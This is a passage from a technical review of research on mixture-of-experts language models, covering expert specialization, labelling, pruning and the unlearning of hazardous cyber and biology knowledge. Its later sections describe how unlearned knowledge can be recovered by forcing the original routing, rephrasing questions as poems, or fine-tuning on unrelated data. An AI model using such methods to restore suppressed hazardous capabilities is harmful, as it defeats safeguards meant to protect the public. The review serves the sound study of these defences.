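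Solutions to the same problem by different writers overlapped by about 60%, and so did solutions to different problems by the same writer. Two attempts at the same problem by the same writer overlapped much more. The way a model writes therefore affected routing about as much as the problem it was solving.

All 30 problems were in mathematics, so the result does not show that routing ignores subject. An overlap of 60% may also be close to chance. Two random sets that each contain three-quarters of a layer's experts would have a Jaccard index of about 0.75 / (2 − 0.75) = 0.6. If all experts were used equally, it would take 80% of them to account for 80% of the selections.

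Routing can also change when a model goes from processing a prompt to generating a response. In the later layers of gpt-oss-20b, an exam question and a passage about the history of Wimbledon were routed to almost the same experts, but expert use diverged once the model began answering the question. Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick then kept only 12 of the 32 experts in each of the last two layers, the ones used most on a single handwritten paragraph. Prediction loss rose by less than 10% on prompts but substantially on responses.

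The suspected reason for this is that gpt-oss-20b opens every response in much the same way, and its last layers already prepare that opening while the model processes the prompt. ERNIE 4.5, a Baidu model that does not reason at length before answering, showed no comparable effect. A label based only on what an expert does during prompt processing could therefore miss important work the expert does while the model generates its response.

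### Neurons that respond to one concept

In *The Expert Strikes Back*, Herbst, Wermter and Lee began by examining the neurons inside experts. An expert turns a hidden state into a list of activations, one per neuron, then multiplies each activation by that neuron's output vector and adds up the results. In a dense model, a single neuron often responds to several unrelated concepts, which makes the neuron hard to interpret.

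Herbst, Wermter and Lee measured how many neurons it takes to detect a concept. Their 58 concepts covered parts of speech, LaTeX, code and ordinary text. For each concept, they collected 5,000 tokens, half of them examples of the concept. They picked the k neurons whose average activations differed most between examples and other tokens, and trained a simple classifier on those neurons alone. They repeated this for values of k from 1 to 64 in 12 models and reported the best layer for each concept, or the best expert in any layer for mixture-of-experts models.

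Classifiers for experts often did almost as well with just one neuron as with many, while those for dense models did much worse with one. OLMoE beat OLMo-7B, a dense model with about seven times as many active parameters. Mixtral, which selects a quarter of its experts, had neurons that were less clean than those of Qwen3-30B-A3B, which selects 6%. Herbst, Wermter and Lee conclude that sparser routing makes neurons respond to fewer concepts.

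However, their method favours models with many experts. It searches one network per layer in a dense model, but 256 experts in total in Mixtral and 6,144 in Qwen3-30B-A3B. A larger search produces a higher maximum even if the typical neuron is no cleaner. Each expert's classifier also used only the tokens routed to that expert. If 90% of those tokens were examples of the concept, a classifier that labelled every token as an example would have an F1 score of 0.95. The results are good evidence that most of these concepts have a clean neuron somewhere in a sparse model, but weaker evidence about how clean its neurons are in general.

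### Labelling experts by their strongest outputs

Herbst and colleagues then labelled whole experts. They measured an expert's contribution to a token as the length of its output vector multiplied by its router weight, gᵢ‖Eᵢ(x)‖, because a selected expert may still change the hidden state very little. A language model read the 20 passages where an expert's contribution was highest, along with the tokens its output promoted, and wrote a one-sentence label. Another language model then used the label to tell ten passages where the expert was active from ten where it was not. Herbst and colleagues labelled experts in 14 layers across three models, and most labels had F1 scores above 0.8 on this test.

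| Model and layer | What the expert does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| OLMoE, layer 1 | Completes chemical and biological terms | Responds to "amine" in "glutamine" |
| OLMoE, layer 4 | Continues legal and patent text | Promotes "patents" and "inventor" |
| ERNIE 4.5, layer 15 | Continues phrases after conjunctions | Promotes "like" after "and" |
| OLMoE, layer 15 | Closes LaTeX expressions | Promotes closing braces after bold symbols |
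| Qwen3-30B-A3B, layer 44 | Continues text on Iranian districts | Promotes place names |

Herbst and colleagues conclude that experts specialize in narrow tasks, sometimes within a single domain, rather than in whole domains or individual tokens. To check that the labelled experts affect predictions, they wrote 20 test sentences for each of 30 OLMoE experts, using only the experts' labels. For example, in "We need to address the elephant in the room", the expert being tested should respond to the last "the" and promote "room". In most cases, the labelled expert was among the eight experts in its layer that contributed most to the target word. On sentences written for other experts, the router left it unselected 80% of the time.

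Both figures are less impressive than they seem. OLMoE selects eight experts per token, so ranking in the top eight mostly means that the router selected the expert. If the router used all experts equally, it would skip a given expert on 87.5% of tokens, regardless of that expert's function. The contrast between the two sets of sentences is more informative, because it shows that the labels help predict when an expert runs. Herbst and colleagues call the test causal, but they calculated how far each expert's output pushed towards the target word. They did not disable the expert, so the test does not show that the model needs it.

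They also grouped OLMoE's vocabulary into between 10 and 5,000 clusters and measured how far the words each expert promotes differ from the layer's average. In late layers, the difference was much larger with 5,000 clusters than with 10, which they interpret as evidence that experts perform narrow tasks. But finer clusters tend to increase this measure for any expert, because broad clusters hide differences between the words inside them. An expert in biology as a whole would show the same rise if it promoted some biology words more than others.

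### Unrelated topics in one expert

Because text contains far more fine-grained topics than a layer has experts, Lasy and colleagues reason that each expert must handle several. They argue that these topics are mostly unrelated, rather than related like anatomy and diseases, and call this idea the superposed specialization hypothesis.

One argument is that an expert can handle unrelated topics because they rarely interfere with each other. A network can represent more features than it has neurons if the features that share neurons rarely occur together. Anatomy and diseases often come up at the same token, so storing both in the same neurons would cause confusion. Bruises and diodes rarely come up together, so they can share an expert with little interference.

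Lasy and colleagues also argue that load balancing over a few sequences gives every expert pieces of many domains. If so, experts should be more coherent in models balanced over large and varied batches. They did not train models to test either argument.

They did test whether experts in existing models handle unrelated topics. They again took features from a sparse autoencoder and estimated how much each feature helped an expert's score clear the selection threshold. For each expert, they kept the 20 features that best distinguished the tokens it received, assigning no feature to more than one expert. A language model described each feature, and an algorithm grouped the descriptions by meaning into about 50 clusters.

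An expert's 20 features fell into 11.3 clusters on average in gpt-oss-20b and 10.8 in OLMoE. Lasy and colleagues would expect one cluster if each expert had a single domain. Random assignment to 50 equally large clusters would give

50 × (1 − 0.98²⁰) = 16.6

One randomly chosen expert in gpt-oss-20b responded to words for injuries such as "bruised", to code and scientific notation, to the ends of brand names, and to electronic components such as diodes and resistors.

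These results make it very unlikely that each expert covers one narrow topic. But a single cluster is a strict standard for a domain, because a true biology expert could have features in several of the 50 clusters, and the experts were more coherent than chance. The clusters also reflect what the feature descriptions are about, not the processing that the tokens need. Closing a bracket might be the same operation in a program and in a legal citation, yet fall into different clusters. Lasy and colleagues leave open whether experts group tokens that need similar processing.

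### A direct comparison of the labels

Lasy and colleagues also used the features to describe experts. For each of an expert's 45 most relevant features, a language model took passages in which the feature was active and compared those where the router selected the expert with those where it did not. The model combined the patterns it found into one description of the expert. A second language model used the description to judge which of 100 new passages contained tokens that the expert had processed; 15 did. Lasy and colleagues tested Herbst and colleagues' method in the same way. The table gives average F1 scores.

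| Basis for the prediction | gpt-oss-20b | OLMoE |
|---|---|---|
| Description from 45 features | 0.492 | 0.602 |
| Label from the strongest outputs | 0.383 | 0.305 |
| The expert's 100 most frequent tokens | 0.299 | 0.342 |
| Always predicting that the expert is active | 0.261 | 0.261 |

The feature-based descriptions scored highest at every layer tested. In OLMoE, labels based on the strongest outputs scored lower than a list of frequent tokens, and 19% of these labels scored zero because they were too narrow.

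Herbst and colleagues reported scores above 0.8, but on an easier test. Half of their passages were positive examples, so always predicting that the expert was active would have scored 0.67. Lasy and colleagues add that the positive examples came from the expert's strongest activations and that the scoring instructions allowed looser matches.

An expert can have a narrow job and a wide range of other uses. Suppose it processes 125,000 out of a million tokens. On 2,000 of them it closes LaTeX brackets and produces very large outputs, and on the rest it makes smaller changes related to injuries, brand names and circuits. The 20 passages with its largest outputs would all be LaTeX. The label "closes LaTeX brackets" would correctly describe its strongest effect but only 1.6% of the tokens it processes. Individual neurons in the expert could still be specialized, with one responding only to diodes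 and another only to bruises.

Even the better descriptions are incomplete. In gpt-oss-20b, they matched 64% of the passages that contained tokens the expert had processed, and more than half of the passages they matched contained no such tokens. Increasing the number of features from 25 to 45 lengthened the descriptions by about 90 tokens but raised the score by only 0.03. A short label can therefore be useful for finding an expert that strongly promotes a certain kind of output, but it is a poor guide to everything the model would lose without that expert.

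### Different neurons for different domains

Zhou and colleagues measured which neurons matter for each domain, regardless of which experts contain them. They define a neuron's importance for a domain as

I = ‖w‖ √( Σₜ (pₜaₜ)² )

Here t runs over the domain's tokens, aₜ is the neuron's activation on token t, and ‖w‖ is the length of the neuron's output vector. pₜ is the router's weight for the neuron's expert, and it is zero when the router does not select that expert. Suppose the expert processes two tokens, with router weights of 0.5 and 0.4 and activations of 6 and 10. The products pₜaₜ are 3 and 4, so if the output vector has a length of 2, the importance is 2 × √(9 + 16) = 10.

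This measure produced the overlaps of 58–74% within domains and 15–24% between domains for the top 6.25% of neurons, where chance would give about 6%. Overlap depended on format as well as subject. Across several selection rates, neuron sets for multiple-choice questions and free-form text on the same subject overlapped by 35% on average, compared with 61–67% for samples that shared both subject and format.

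Domains often use different neurons within the same expert. If domains differed only in which experts they used, the neurons inside each expert would keep the same order of importance in every domain. Given how many important neurons each expert contained, the sets of important neurons from different domains would then overlap by 29–49%. The actual overlap was 15–24%, so differences in routing alone can't explain these results.

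Zhou and colleagues then tested whether each domain's neurons are concentrated in particular experts. They took the neurons that ranked in the top 6.25% for exactly one domain and calculated an enrichment ratio:

F = domain's share of these neurons in the expert / domain's share of these neurons in the layer

If code accounts for 30% of the neurons in one expert but 10% in the whole layer, F is 3. Zhou and colleagues call an expert enriched for a domain if F is above 1 by more than chance would explain. On average, 13–23% of experts were enriched for a given domain, and those experts contained 66–83% of the domain's exclusive neurons.

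Enrichment also predicted routing on new text. The median correlation between enrichment and an expert's preference for the domain was between 0.37 and 0.67, depending on the model. The table shows how much of the routing went to the enriched experts.

| Model | Enriched share of experts | Share of own domain's selections | Share of other domains' selections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 16% | 40% | 14% |
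| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 14% | 31% | 12% |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 13% | 32% | 11% |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 18% | 36% | 16% |
| OLMoE | 17% | 30% | 17% |
| Qwen1.5-MoE | 23% | 27% | 23% |

In every model, the enriched experts process more of their own domain than of others, which explains why researchers find domain preferences. But they also process nearly an average share of other domains' selections, and most of their own domain's selections go to other experts. In OLMoE, deleting one domain's enriched experts would remove experts that handle 30% of that domain's selections and 17% of every other domain's, on average.

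### How neurons change during training

Neurons inside an expert can change in importance while the expert's own importance appears stable. Zhou and colleagues compared successive checkpoints from the pretraining of OLMoE and OpenMoE. They ranked neurons by importance within each layer, then ranked experts by the total importance of their neurons. The median correlation between one checkpoint's ranking and the next was 0.99 for experts and 0.94 for neurons in OLMoE, and 0.92 and 0.84 in OpenMoE. The changes accumulated, so the correlation between OLMoE's first and last neuron rankings was only 0.34.

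Shifts in routing did not fully explain the changes in neuron ranking. Zhou and colleagues found 240 cases in OLMoE in which the ranking had changed substantially even though at most 5% of the load had moved between experts. In 209 of these cases, they found the same pattern on new text.

After pretraining, supervised fine-tuning (training on example responses) changed the neuron rankings the most. The correlation between rankings before and after this step was 0.97 in OLMoE and 0.85 in Instella, another open mixture-of-experts model. Later training steps changed the rankings very little. An expert's label from midway through pretraining may therefore be out of date by the end even if its load hasn't changed, but a label from after fine-tuning should stay accurate through the later steps.

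### Removing neurons instead of experts

To test whether models depend on these neurons, Zhou and colleagues set the top 10% of neurons for one domain to zero in every layer. For comparison, they removed 10% of neurons at random. The table shows percent accuracy for two of the six models. HumanEval is a set of programming problems.

| Test | Neurons removed | Qwen3.5 | OLMoE |
|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | None | 98.2 | 37.2 |
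| HumanEval | Random 10% | 93.3 | 21.3 |
| HumanEval | Top 10% for code | 0 | 0 |
| GSM8K | None | 97.1 | 68.2 |
| GSM8K | Random 10% | 96.6 | 54.4 |
| GSM8K | Top 10% for free-form mathematics | 1.0 | 0 |
| C-Eval | None | 84.4 | 37.4 |
| C-Eval | Random 10% | 82.8 | 34.6 |
| C-Eval | Top 10% for free-form Chinese | 76.8 | 24.1 |
| C-Eval | Top 10% for Chinese multiple choice | 37.4 | 24.2 |

The models need these neurons for the matching tests. But Zhou and colleagues tested each damaged model only on the domain whose neurons they had removed, and some of those neurons also matter to other domains. The experiment therefore doesn't show that removing the code neurons leaves other abilities intact, since a model that could no longer write coherent text would also score zero on HumanEval. It also doesn't show that the abilities are stored only in these neurons, because Zhou and colleagues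 didn't try to recover the lost abilities through brief retraining.

The C-Eval results in Qwen3.5 suggest that removing neurons can damage some abilities more than others, but that the difference depends partly on question format. C-Eval consists of multiple-choice questions in Chinese. Removing the neurons most important for free-form Chinese lowered the score by less than 8 points, while removing an equal number chosen using multiple-choice questions lowered it by 47. A set of neurons that appears to contain a model's knowledge of a subject may partly contain its ability to answer in a certain format.

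When the aim is to shrink a model without losing its general abilities, removing neurons sometimes works better than removing whole experts and sometimes works worse. Zhou and colleagues compared REAP, which removes whole experts, with two methods that remove the least important neurons. When they kept 75% of GLM-4.7-Flash, the better neuron method averaged 71.9% on 11 tests, compared with 69.0% for REAP and 74.7% for the intact model. But when they kept only half of Qwen3-30B-A3B, REAP averaged 60.8% and the better neuron method 52.7%.

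## Disabling experts in ordinarily trained models

Whole experts are easier to remove than scattered neurons because each is a separate block of weights with its own router row. Researchers have disabled groups of experts in models trained without removal in mind. Disabling some groups reduces performance on one subject more than on others, but none of these experiments establishes that a group holds a subject's knowledge exclusively.

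### What remains after an expert is disabled

To disable an expert, engineers usually set its router score to minus infinity before the router selects the top k. The layer still runs k experts, because the next-ranked expert takes the disabled one's place. In most recent models, the weights of the selected experts still add up to 1.

Suppose a layer selects two experts and a token's scores for experts A to D are 3, 2, 1.5 and 0. A and B run, with weights of 0.73 and 0.27. If an engineer disables A, then B and C run, with weights of 0.62 and 0.38. If the engineer disables both A and B, then C gets 0.82 and D, which has the lowest score, gets 0.18. Removing many experts therefore takes away their output and also adds the output of experts that the router scored low for that token.

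When only one expert is missing, the expert that replaces it is often good enough. Athmaram and colleagues removed one expert that the router had selected for a concept, such as religion or clock times, and compared the damage with the effect of removing a matched expert. Over 64 prompts per concept, they found no reliable drop specific to the concept. They suggest that the model may compensate for a single missing expert.

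Disabling routed experts also leaves the rest of the model in place. Tang, Tang and colleagues (2025) estimate in *Unveiling Hidden Collaboration within Mixture-of-Experts in Large Language Models* that 14.7 billion of DeepSeekMoE's 16.4 billion parameters are in the routed experts. Removing half of those experts leaves about 9 billion parameters, including the attention layers, the embeddings and the shared experts, which may hold some of the same knowledge.

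Researchers test the experts a domain uses most in two ways. They keep only those experts, to see whether they are sufficient for the domain, or remove them, to see whether they are necessary. The results can differ, for example when experts A and B have both learned the same chemistry. A is then sufficient for chemistry without B, but unnecessary while B is present. Neither test can show that a domain's facts are stored only in those experts, because even a group that passes both might only give access to facts stored in attention or in a shared expert.

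### Removing one domain's experts from DeepSeek-R1

The best-known removal test comes from *Domain-Specific Pruning of Large Mixture-of-Experts Models with Few-shot Demonstrations*, by Dong, Peng and colleagues. They ranked the 256 routed experts in each layer of DeepSeek-R1 by total router weight, separately for mathematics, science and programming questions. For each domain, they then removed the experts that were in its top 128 but not in the top 128 for either other domain. The table gives percent accuracy on AIME24 (mathematics), GPQA Diamond (science) and LiveCodeBench (programming).

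| Experts removed | AIME24 | GPQA Diamond | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77.08 | 70.91 | 63.32 |
| Mathematics | 67.33 | 69.19 | 65.27 |
| Science | 79.33 | 59.09 | 61.07 |
| Code | 78.67 | 71.72 | 55.68 |

Each removal lowered the score in its own domain by between 7.6 and 11.8 points and changed the other scores by at most 2.25 points. This is good evidence that the model relies on these experts more for one domain than for the other two.

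Disabling the experts also leaves most of the ability intact. The models kept 83–88% of their original scores. On GPQA Diamond, where guessing scores 25%, the model without its science experts kept about three-quarters of its original margin over guessing.

Some of the test sets are small. AIME24 has 30 problems, so a fall of 9.75 points is about three problems. Dong and colleagues averaged over repeated runs, which reduces the randomness in the model's answers but not the uncertainty from having so few problems. GPQA Diamond has 198 questions, and the loss there was about 23.

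The design also favours a selective result. The rule never removes an expert that ranks in another tested domain's top 128, so it protects the other two domains. It doesn't protect law or medicine, which Dong and colleagues did not test here. They also don't state how many experts they removed or compare the damage with that from removing the same number at random. Removing the other two domains' experts serves as a partial control, but the three groups may differ in size.

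The result also depends on how the experts are ranked. When Dong and colleagues repeated the test with a different measure of importance, the loss was 12.7 points in science but only 4.4 in mathematics and 1.1 in code. The loss in code was no larger than some of the changes outside the targeted domain. They suspect that the new ranking found fewer experts specific to one domain, because the domains' lists overlapped more.

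### Removal with a random control

Salomone, Gandhi and Asaria (2026), in *How Modular Is a Frontier Mixture-of-Experts?*, included the missing control. They studied Cohere's Command A+, which has 218 billion parameters, 128 routed experts per layer and one shared expert. Before disabling any experts, they selected six groups of 16 that the router favoured for Arabic, Spanish, Chinese, mathematics, code or general questions.

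Salomone and colleagues counted a group of experts as a module if disabling it raised the loss on its own kind of text by more than disabling 16 random experts typically did, and raised the loss on related kinds of text by no more than a third as much as on its own. They compared languages only with other languages, and abilities only with other abilities. Their strict version required both results to hold across the 95% confidence intervals.

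| Group disabled | Rise in loss on its own text | Threshold from random groups | Largest rise on related text | Passes strict test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arabic | 1.80 | 0.64 | 0.43 | yes |
| Spanish | 1.29 | 0.58 | 0.43 | no |
| Chinese | 0.63 | 0.42 | 0.37 | no |
| Mathematics | 0.37 | 0.15 | 0.08 | no |
| Code | 0.49 | 0.08 | 0.17 | no |
| General | 0.10 | 0.19 | – | no |

For five of the six groups, disabling the group hurt the model more on that group's own text than disabling random experts did, but only the Arabic group passed the strict test. Disabling it raised perplexity on Arabic from 8.2 to 49. Arabic has its own script, so a router can distinguish it from the tokens alone. This result is therefore weak evidence that experts hold separate bodies of subject knowledge.

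For the other groups, the results depended on the measurement. The mathematics group looked fairly selective when Salomone and colleagues measured the probability the model assigned to correct solutions. But when they had the model solve problems, disabling the group lowered its score by 16 points in mathematics and 11 points on the general test MMLU-Pro, though these tests used only 25 and 80 questions. Disabling the code group made the model much worse at predicting code, but it still solved as many of 60 programming problems as before.

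The study may underestimate specialization because it appears to define each group as 16 expert numbers and block those same numbers in every layer. Expert 30 in one layer has no built-in connection with expert 30 in the next, so a domain's specialists could have different numbers in different layers. Ranking experts separately in each layer, as Dong and colleagues did, avoids this problem.

The experts a model needs may also differ from one fact to the next. Bandarkar, Ansell and Cohn (2026), in *Knowledge Localization in Mixture-of-Experts LLMs Using Cross-Lingual Inconsistency*, asked two models the same factual questions in up to 42 languages. One question was which species people first associate with making stone tools. For each question, they looked for experts that the router weighted more heavily in the languages where the model answered correctly than in those where it failed. They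 excluded the first and last layers and any experts that ranked highly for many questions.

Disabling about 20 of some 6,000 experts (0.3%), chosen separately for each question, stopped the model from answering correctly in over 40% of cases. That is a large effect for so few experts, but the method works only for facts that a model recalls in some languages and not in others, and Bandarkar and colleagues expect such facts to be unusually fragile. They take the model's correct answers in the remaining cases, more than half of the total, as a sign that it stores knowledge redundantly and across many experts.

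The neurons important for a domain can also be spread across experts, as Zhou and colleagues found when they removed the neurons most important for code and ran programming tests. Removing an equal number of the neurons least important across all domains lowered scores on those tests by less than five points.

### Keeping only one domain's experts

Dong and colleagues also kept a fixed number of experts per layer and discarded the rest. They chose the experts using 25 sample questions from a domain, along with the model's own answers. The table compares four ways of choosing the experts, and the last column shows results on a medical licensing exam.

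| Experts kept per layer | Chosen by | AIME24 | GPQA Diamond | LiveCodeBench | Medical exam |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 256 (all) | – | 77.08 | 70.91 | 63.32 | 92.66 |
| 128 | Random choice | 8.33 | 34.95 | 20.96 | 57.66 |
| 128 | Frequency of use | 19.33 | 59.60 | 36.08 | 61.51 |
| 128 | Total router weight | 70.10 | 63.78 | 47.60 | 80.36 |
| 128 | EASY-EP | 79.17 | 70.12 | 61.11 | 91.67 |
| 64 | Frequency of use | 0.00 | 17.68 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
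| 64 | Total router weight | 2.67 | 46.83 | 14.97 | 0.86 |
| 64 | EASY-EP | 72.81 | 67.47 | 42.51 | 26.63 |

With the best method, half of the experts were enough for nearly full performance. A quarter were enough for most of the mathematics and science scores, but not for the medical exam.

EASY-EP, the method that Dong and colleagues propose, scores an expert as

I(E) = Σₜ gₜ ‖E(xₜ)‖ (1 − cos(hₜ, h′ₜ))

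As in *The Expert Strikes Back*, an expert's contribution to a token is its router weight, gₜ, times the length of its output. An expert with a weight of 0.1 and an output of length 20 contributes 2, more than the 1.2 from an expert with a weight of 0.3 and an output of length 4. The contribution is then multiplied by one minus the cosine similarity between the hidden states hₜ and h′ₜ, which measures how much the routed experts together change the hidden state's direction. A token with a cosine of 0.99 therefore counts a twentieth as much as one with a cosine of 0.8.

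Both parts of the score help find experts that the router rarely uses but that have a large effect when used. With 64 experts kept, EASY-EP reached 72.81% on AIME24. This fell to 70.00% when the output length was removed from the score, to 65.33% when the token factor was removed, and to 2.67% when both were removed.

The effect of pruning can depend on a few experts. Two lists of 128 experts, one chosen by frequency and the other by router weight, were about 90% the same, so they differed by roughly 13 experts per layer. Yet the model scored 19% on AIME24 with one list and 70% with the other. A poor result after pruning may therefore mean only that the ranking missed a few essential experts.

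Some of the scores for the simpler methods are doubtful. Dong and colleagues report identical science and code scores for DeepSeek-R1 and DeepSeek-V3 under ranking by router weight with 128 experts, which is unlikely for two different models. Their ablation also lists different scores from those above for the same ranking with 64 experts: 20.20% on GPQA Diamond and 0% on LiveCodeBench. The large differences on AIME24 do not have these problems.

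The sample text used to choose experts matters as much as the formula. When Dong and colleagues chose 128 experts using mathematics text like that in pretraining data, the model scored only 29.33% on AIME24, and it scored zero when they used ordinary web text. A set of experts that suffices for competition problems therefore includes some that the model needs for long reasoning, which appears in its own answers but rarely in textbooks.

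DeepSeek-V3, which does not reason at length before answering, still scored 84.57% on the medical exam with 64 experts per layer, compared with 87.51% with all its experts. Dong and colleagues suggest that pruned reasoning models may keep their knowledge of a domain but lose the ability to generate long answers. If so, DeepSeek-R1's score of 26.63% after pruning greatly understates the medical knowledge it has left.

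### How well one domain's experts serve another

If each domain's knowledge were in its own experts, a model that kept only its science experts would fail at mathematics. Dong and colleagues tested this with the 128 experts that EASY-EP chose for each domain:

| Experts kept for | AIME24 | GPQA Diamond | LiveCodeBench | Medical exam |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 79.17 | 46.91 | 46.11 | 46.43 |
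| Science | 64.64 | 70.12 | 53.59 | 75.88 |
| Code | 38.00 | 39.90 | 61.11 | 41.79 |

Each group did best in its own domain, but the science group kept most of the model's performance in all four. A single group of 128 experts, chosen using the combined samples of all the domains, averaged 61.47% on eight tests, compared with 67.20% for the intact model. Many experts evidently serve several domains.

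Tang and colleagues ran a similar test on mathematics, computer science, physics, law and psychology. They grouped experts that tend to be active together, then discarded the least-used groups until half of the experts remained. The loss of accuracy varied greatly with both the domain they pruned for and the domain they tested. The largest losses involved law, and the smallest was 5.7% of the original accuracy. They conclude that the model distributes knowledge unevenly, with some domains relying more on specialized experts than others.

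This is weaker evidence than the DeepSeek-R1 results. The main text names a Phi model for the experiment, but the appendix attributes all pruning to DeepSeekMoE. The domain test also has no random-pruning baseline. Random pruning might also reduce performance on law more than on physics, because law questions are easier to disrupt.

Much smaller subsets of experts usually fail. The EMO study, for example, found that standard models performed poorly with only a small share of their experts.

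### How unlearning shifts the router

Developers can also try to change what experts contain instead of deleting them. Unlearning trains a finished model to perform badly on a "forget set", such as texts about cyberattacks, while still performing well on other text. *SEUF* (Zhuang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) reports that unlearning worked much worse for mixture-of-experts models than for dense ones, in large part because of the router.

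Zhuang and colleagues recorded which experts processed the forget set during unlearning. At the start, six to nine of the 64 experts in each layer of DeepSeek-V2-Lite processed most of it. The router gradually sent the text to other experts instead. The loss on the forget set rose as intended, but partly because these experts had never learned to process that text. Unlearning then damaged them too, impairing their other functions.

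Fixing the router's weights did not prevent the shift. A router's choice depends on the hidden state it receives, and changes to experts in earlier layers alter that hidden state.

One control shows that a model can score poorly on a test of dangerous knowledge even when its experts are unchanged. When the team trained only the routers of Qwen1.5-MoE, accuracy on WMDP-Cyber, a four-option test of knowledge useful for cyberattacks, fell from 41.9% to 25.3%, the level of guessing. The model also became nearly useless, with its MMLU score falling from 59.8% to 29.8%.

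The proposed remedy, SEUF, picks the one expert in the model with the highest average router weight on the forget set. It updates only that expert and its router, about 0.06% of the parameters. An extra anchor loss, ‖g − a‖², keeps the router sending tokens to that expert. Here g is the vector of router weights in that layer, and a has a 1 for the target expert and 0s for the rest.

SEUF works with different unlearning methods. Gradient ascent trains the model to give the forget set a lower probability. RMU pushes the model's hidden states on the forget set towards a random direction and holds its hidden states on other text in place. The table gives accuracy in percent. A successful method brings WMDP-Cyber accuracy close to 25 and leaves MMLU accuracy unchanged.

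| Method | Qwen1.5-MoE: WMDP-Cyber | Qwen1.5-MoE: MMLU | DeepSeek-V2-Lite: WMDP-Cyber | DeepSeek-V2-Lite: MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.9 | 59.8 | 38.0 | 55.5 |
| Gradient ascent | 29.5 | 33.9 | 24.6 | 31.5 |
| Gradient ascent with SEUF | 29.9 | 50.1 | 27.0 | 51.0 |
| RMU | 26.1 | 35.6 | 25.3 | 45.4 |
| RMU with SEUF | 25.4 | 53.5 | 28.6 | 54.2 |
| RMU on a random expert | 35.1 | 59.5 | 27.2 | 51.8 |

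SEUF preserved general ability much better than unrestricted unlearning, but it's less clear that the chosen expert contained the target knowledge. In Qwen1.5-MoE, applying RMU to a random expert left much more of the knowledge accessible than applying it to the chosen one. In DeepSeek-V2-Lite, using a random expert caused slightly more forgetting and reduced MMLU accuracy by only 2.4 points more. Zhuang and colleagues ran each experiment once, so small differences may be noise. Corrupting one expert's output can also disrupt every later layer, regardless of what knowledge the expert held.

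Xie, Lin and colleagues (2026) dispute that one expert is enough. In *Routing-Aware Expert Calibration for Machine Unlearning in Mixture-of-Experts Language Models*, they found that several experts per model are unusually active on the forget set. They also identified another reason for the collateral damage, which is that the router can select an expert for a much larger share of forget tokens than of the tokens meant to preserve general ability. If those shares are 30% and 3%, the expert gets ten times as much exposure to the forgetting objective as to the protective one. They update all the unusually active experts and give extra weight to protective tokens that reach them. At similar levels of forgetting, Qwen1.5-MoE scored 58.2% on MMLU with their method and 49.2% with SEUF.

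### Constraining the router

Zhu, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *GRIP*, limit how unlearning can change the router and leave all the experts free to change. The aim is for text outside the forget set to keep its original experts. If expert j was among those selected for a hidden state x from such text, any change Δ to the expert's router row must satisfy

Δ · x = 0

so the expert's score on x stays the same. If the router did not select expert j for x, its score may rise, but not enough to displace a selected expert.

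For example, let x = (1, 2) and suppose unlearning would change the router weights by Δ = (0.3, 0.1), which would raise the score by 0.3 × 1 + 0.1 × 2 = 0.5. GRIP subtracts the part of the change that points along x, which is 0.1 × (1, 2), and leaves (0.2, −0.1). The score on x then changes by 0.2 − 0.2 = 0. The score on a different hidden state, such as (2, −1), still rises by 0.5, so unlearning can still change the router in some ways. In practice, GRIP enforces these conditions only approximately, on small batches. A version that uses less compute lets unlearning finish and then adjusts each router to restore its original scores as closely as possible.

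Zhu and colleagues measure routing stability on text the model should retain, using the Jaccard similarity between the experts selected before and after unlearning. The table shows their results for RMU on Qwen3-30B-A3B.

| Constraint on the router | WMDP-Cyber | Accuracy on retained knowledge | Routing stability |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 26% | 35% | 0.43 |
| Router weights frozen | 26% | 32% | 0.57 |
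| SEUF | 25% | 58% | 0.89 |
| GRIP during unlearning | 24% | 65% | 0.96 |
| GRIP after unlearning | 28% | 66% | 0.99 |

Stability rose from 0.21–0.45 to at least 0.94 across four unlearning methods. Training took 1.71 times as long with the constraint and 1.21 times as long with the later adjustment.

Freezing the router satisfies all of GRIP's conditions, yet it did no better than applying no constraint at all. The conditions alone therefore can't account for GRIP's improvement. The router changes that GRIP still permits must help too, perhaps because they let the router adapt as the experts' outputs drift.

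Zhu and colleagues then checked whether unlearning had erased the knowledge or only routed inputs away from the experts that held it. They forced the unlearned models to use the experts that the original router would have selected. This raised accuracy on WMDP from 26% to 37% in the model unlearned without constraints and from 25% to 33% in the SEUF model, but only from 24% to 27% in the GRIP model. Rerouting had therefore hidden some of the knowledge, and the attack recovered less of it after GRIP. But even 37% is not far above guessing. Either unlearning had damaged most of the relevant knowledge, or changes elsewhere in the model prevented the original experts from producing correct answers.

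Results were similar when the prompt included five worked examples or when the questions were rephrased as poems. Accuracy was 37–38% after unconstrained unlearning, 33–34% after SEUF and 28–29% after GRIP.

### Whether the knowledge comes back

Forcing the original experts to run and rewording questions are mild tests, because neither changes the model's weights. Anyone who downloads an open model can also train it further. Jin, Ma and colleagues (*Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control*, 2026) applied nine unlearning methods to three mixture-of-experts models. They then did ordinary fine-tuning on the resulting models that were still usable, with 250 million tokens of instruction data from which the life-science material had been removed.

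In Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, RMU cut accuracy on WMDP-Bio, a test of hazardous biology knowledge, from 83.2% to 44.1%, and fine-tuning brought it back to 78.3%. In Gemma 4, another method cut accuracy from 78.9% to 28.6%, close to guessing, and fine-tuning brought it back to 77.4%. The fine-tuning text was not about biology, so most of the knowledge must have remained in the weights while the scores were low.

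The removal tests on DeepSeek-R1 and Command A+ included no such retraining, so they don't show whether the models lost the knowledge or only a step in using it. Removing a few experts at random may hardly change the score. When Jin and colleagues randomly removed eight of the 264 experts in each layer of a model, its accuracy on WMDP-Bio fell only from 79.4% to 78.9%.

Jin and colleagues retrained models after removing experts chosen for hazardous biology. These were not ordinary experts, because the researchers had added them to each model and trained them to take over the hazardous knowledge. Qwen3.5 scored 62.9% after the removal, 32.4% after a round of RMU, and 63.0% after fine-tuning. The corresponding scores for Intern-S2, a model from Shanghai AI Laboratory, were 64.3%, 29.6% and 64.6%. In these two models, fine-tuning seems to have undone the suppression by RMU but not the loss of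 the experts. Gemma 4 scored 70.2% after the removal and 33.6% after RMU, and fine-tuning brought it only partly back, to 55.7%.

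## Training experts so that removing them removes knowledge

Ordinary training does not confine knowledge of a subject to particular experts, so deleting experts tends to leave much of that knowledge in place. Several teams have therefore changed the training so that text on a subject mainly trains experts that a developer can later remove.

### One expert for each labelled source

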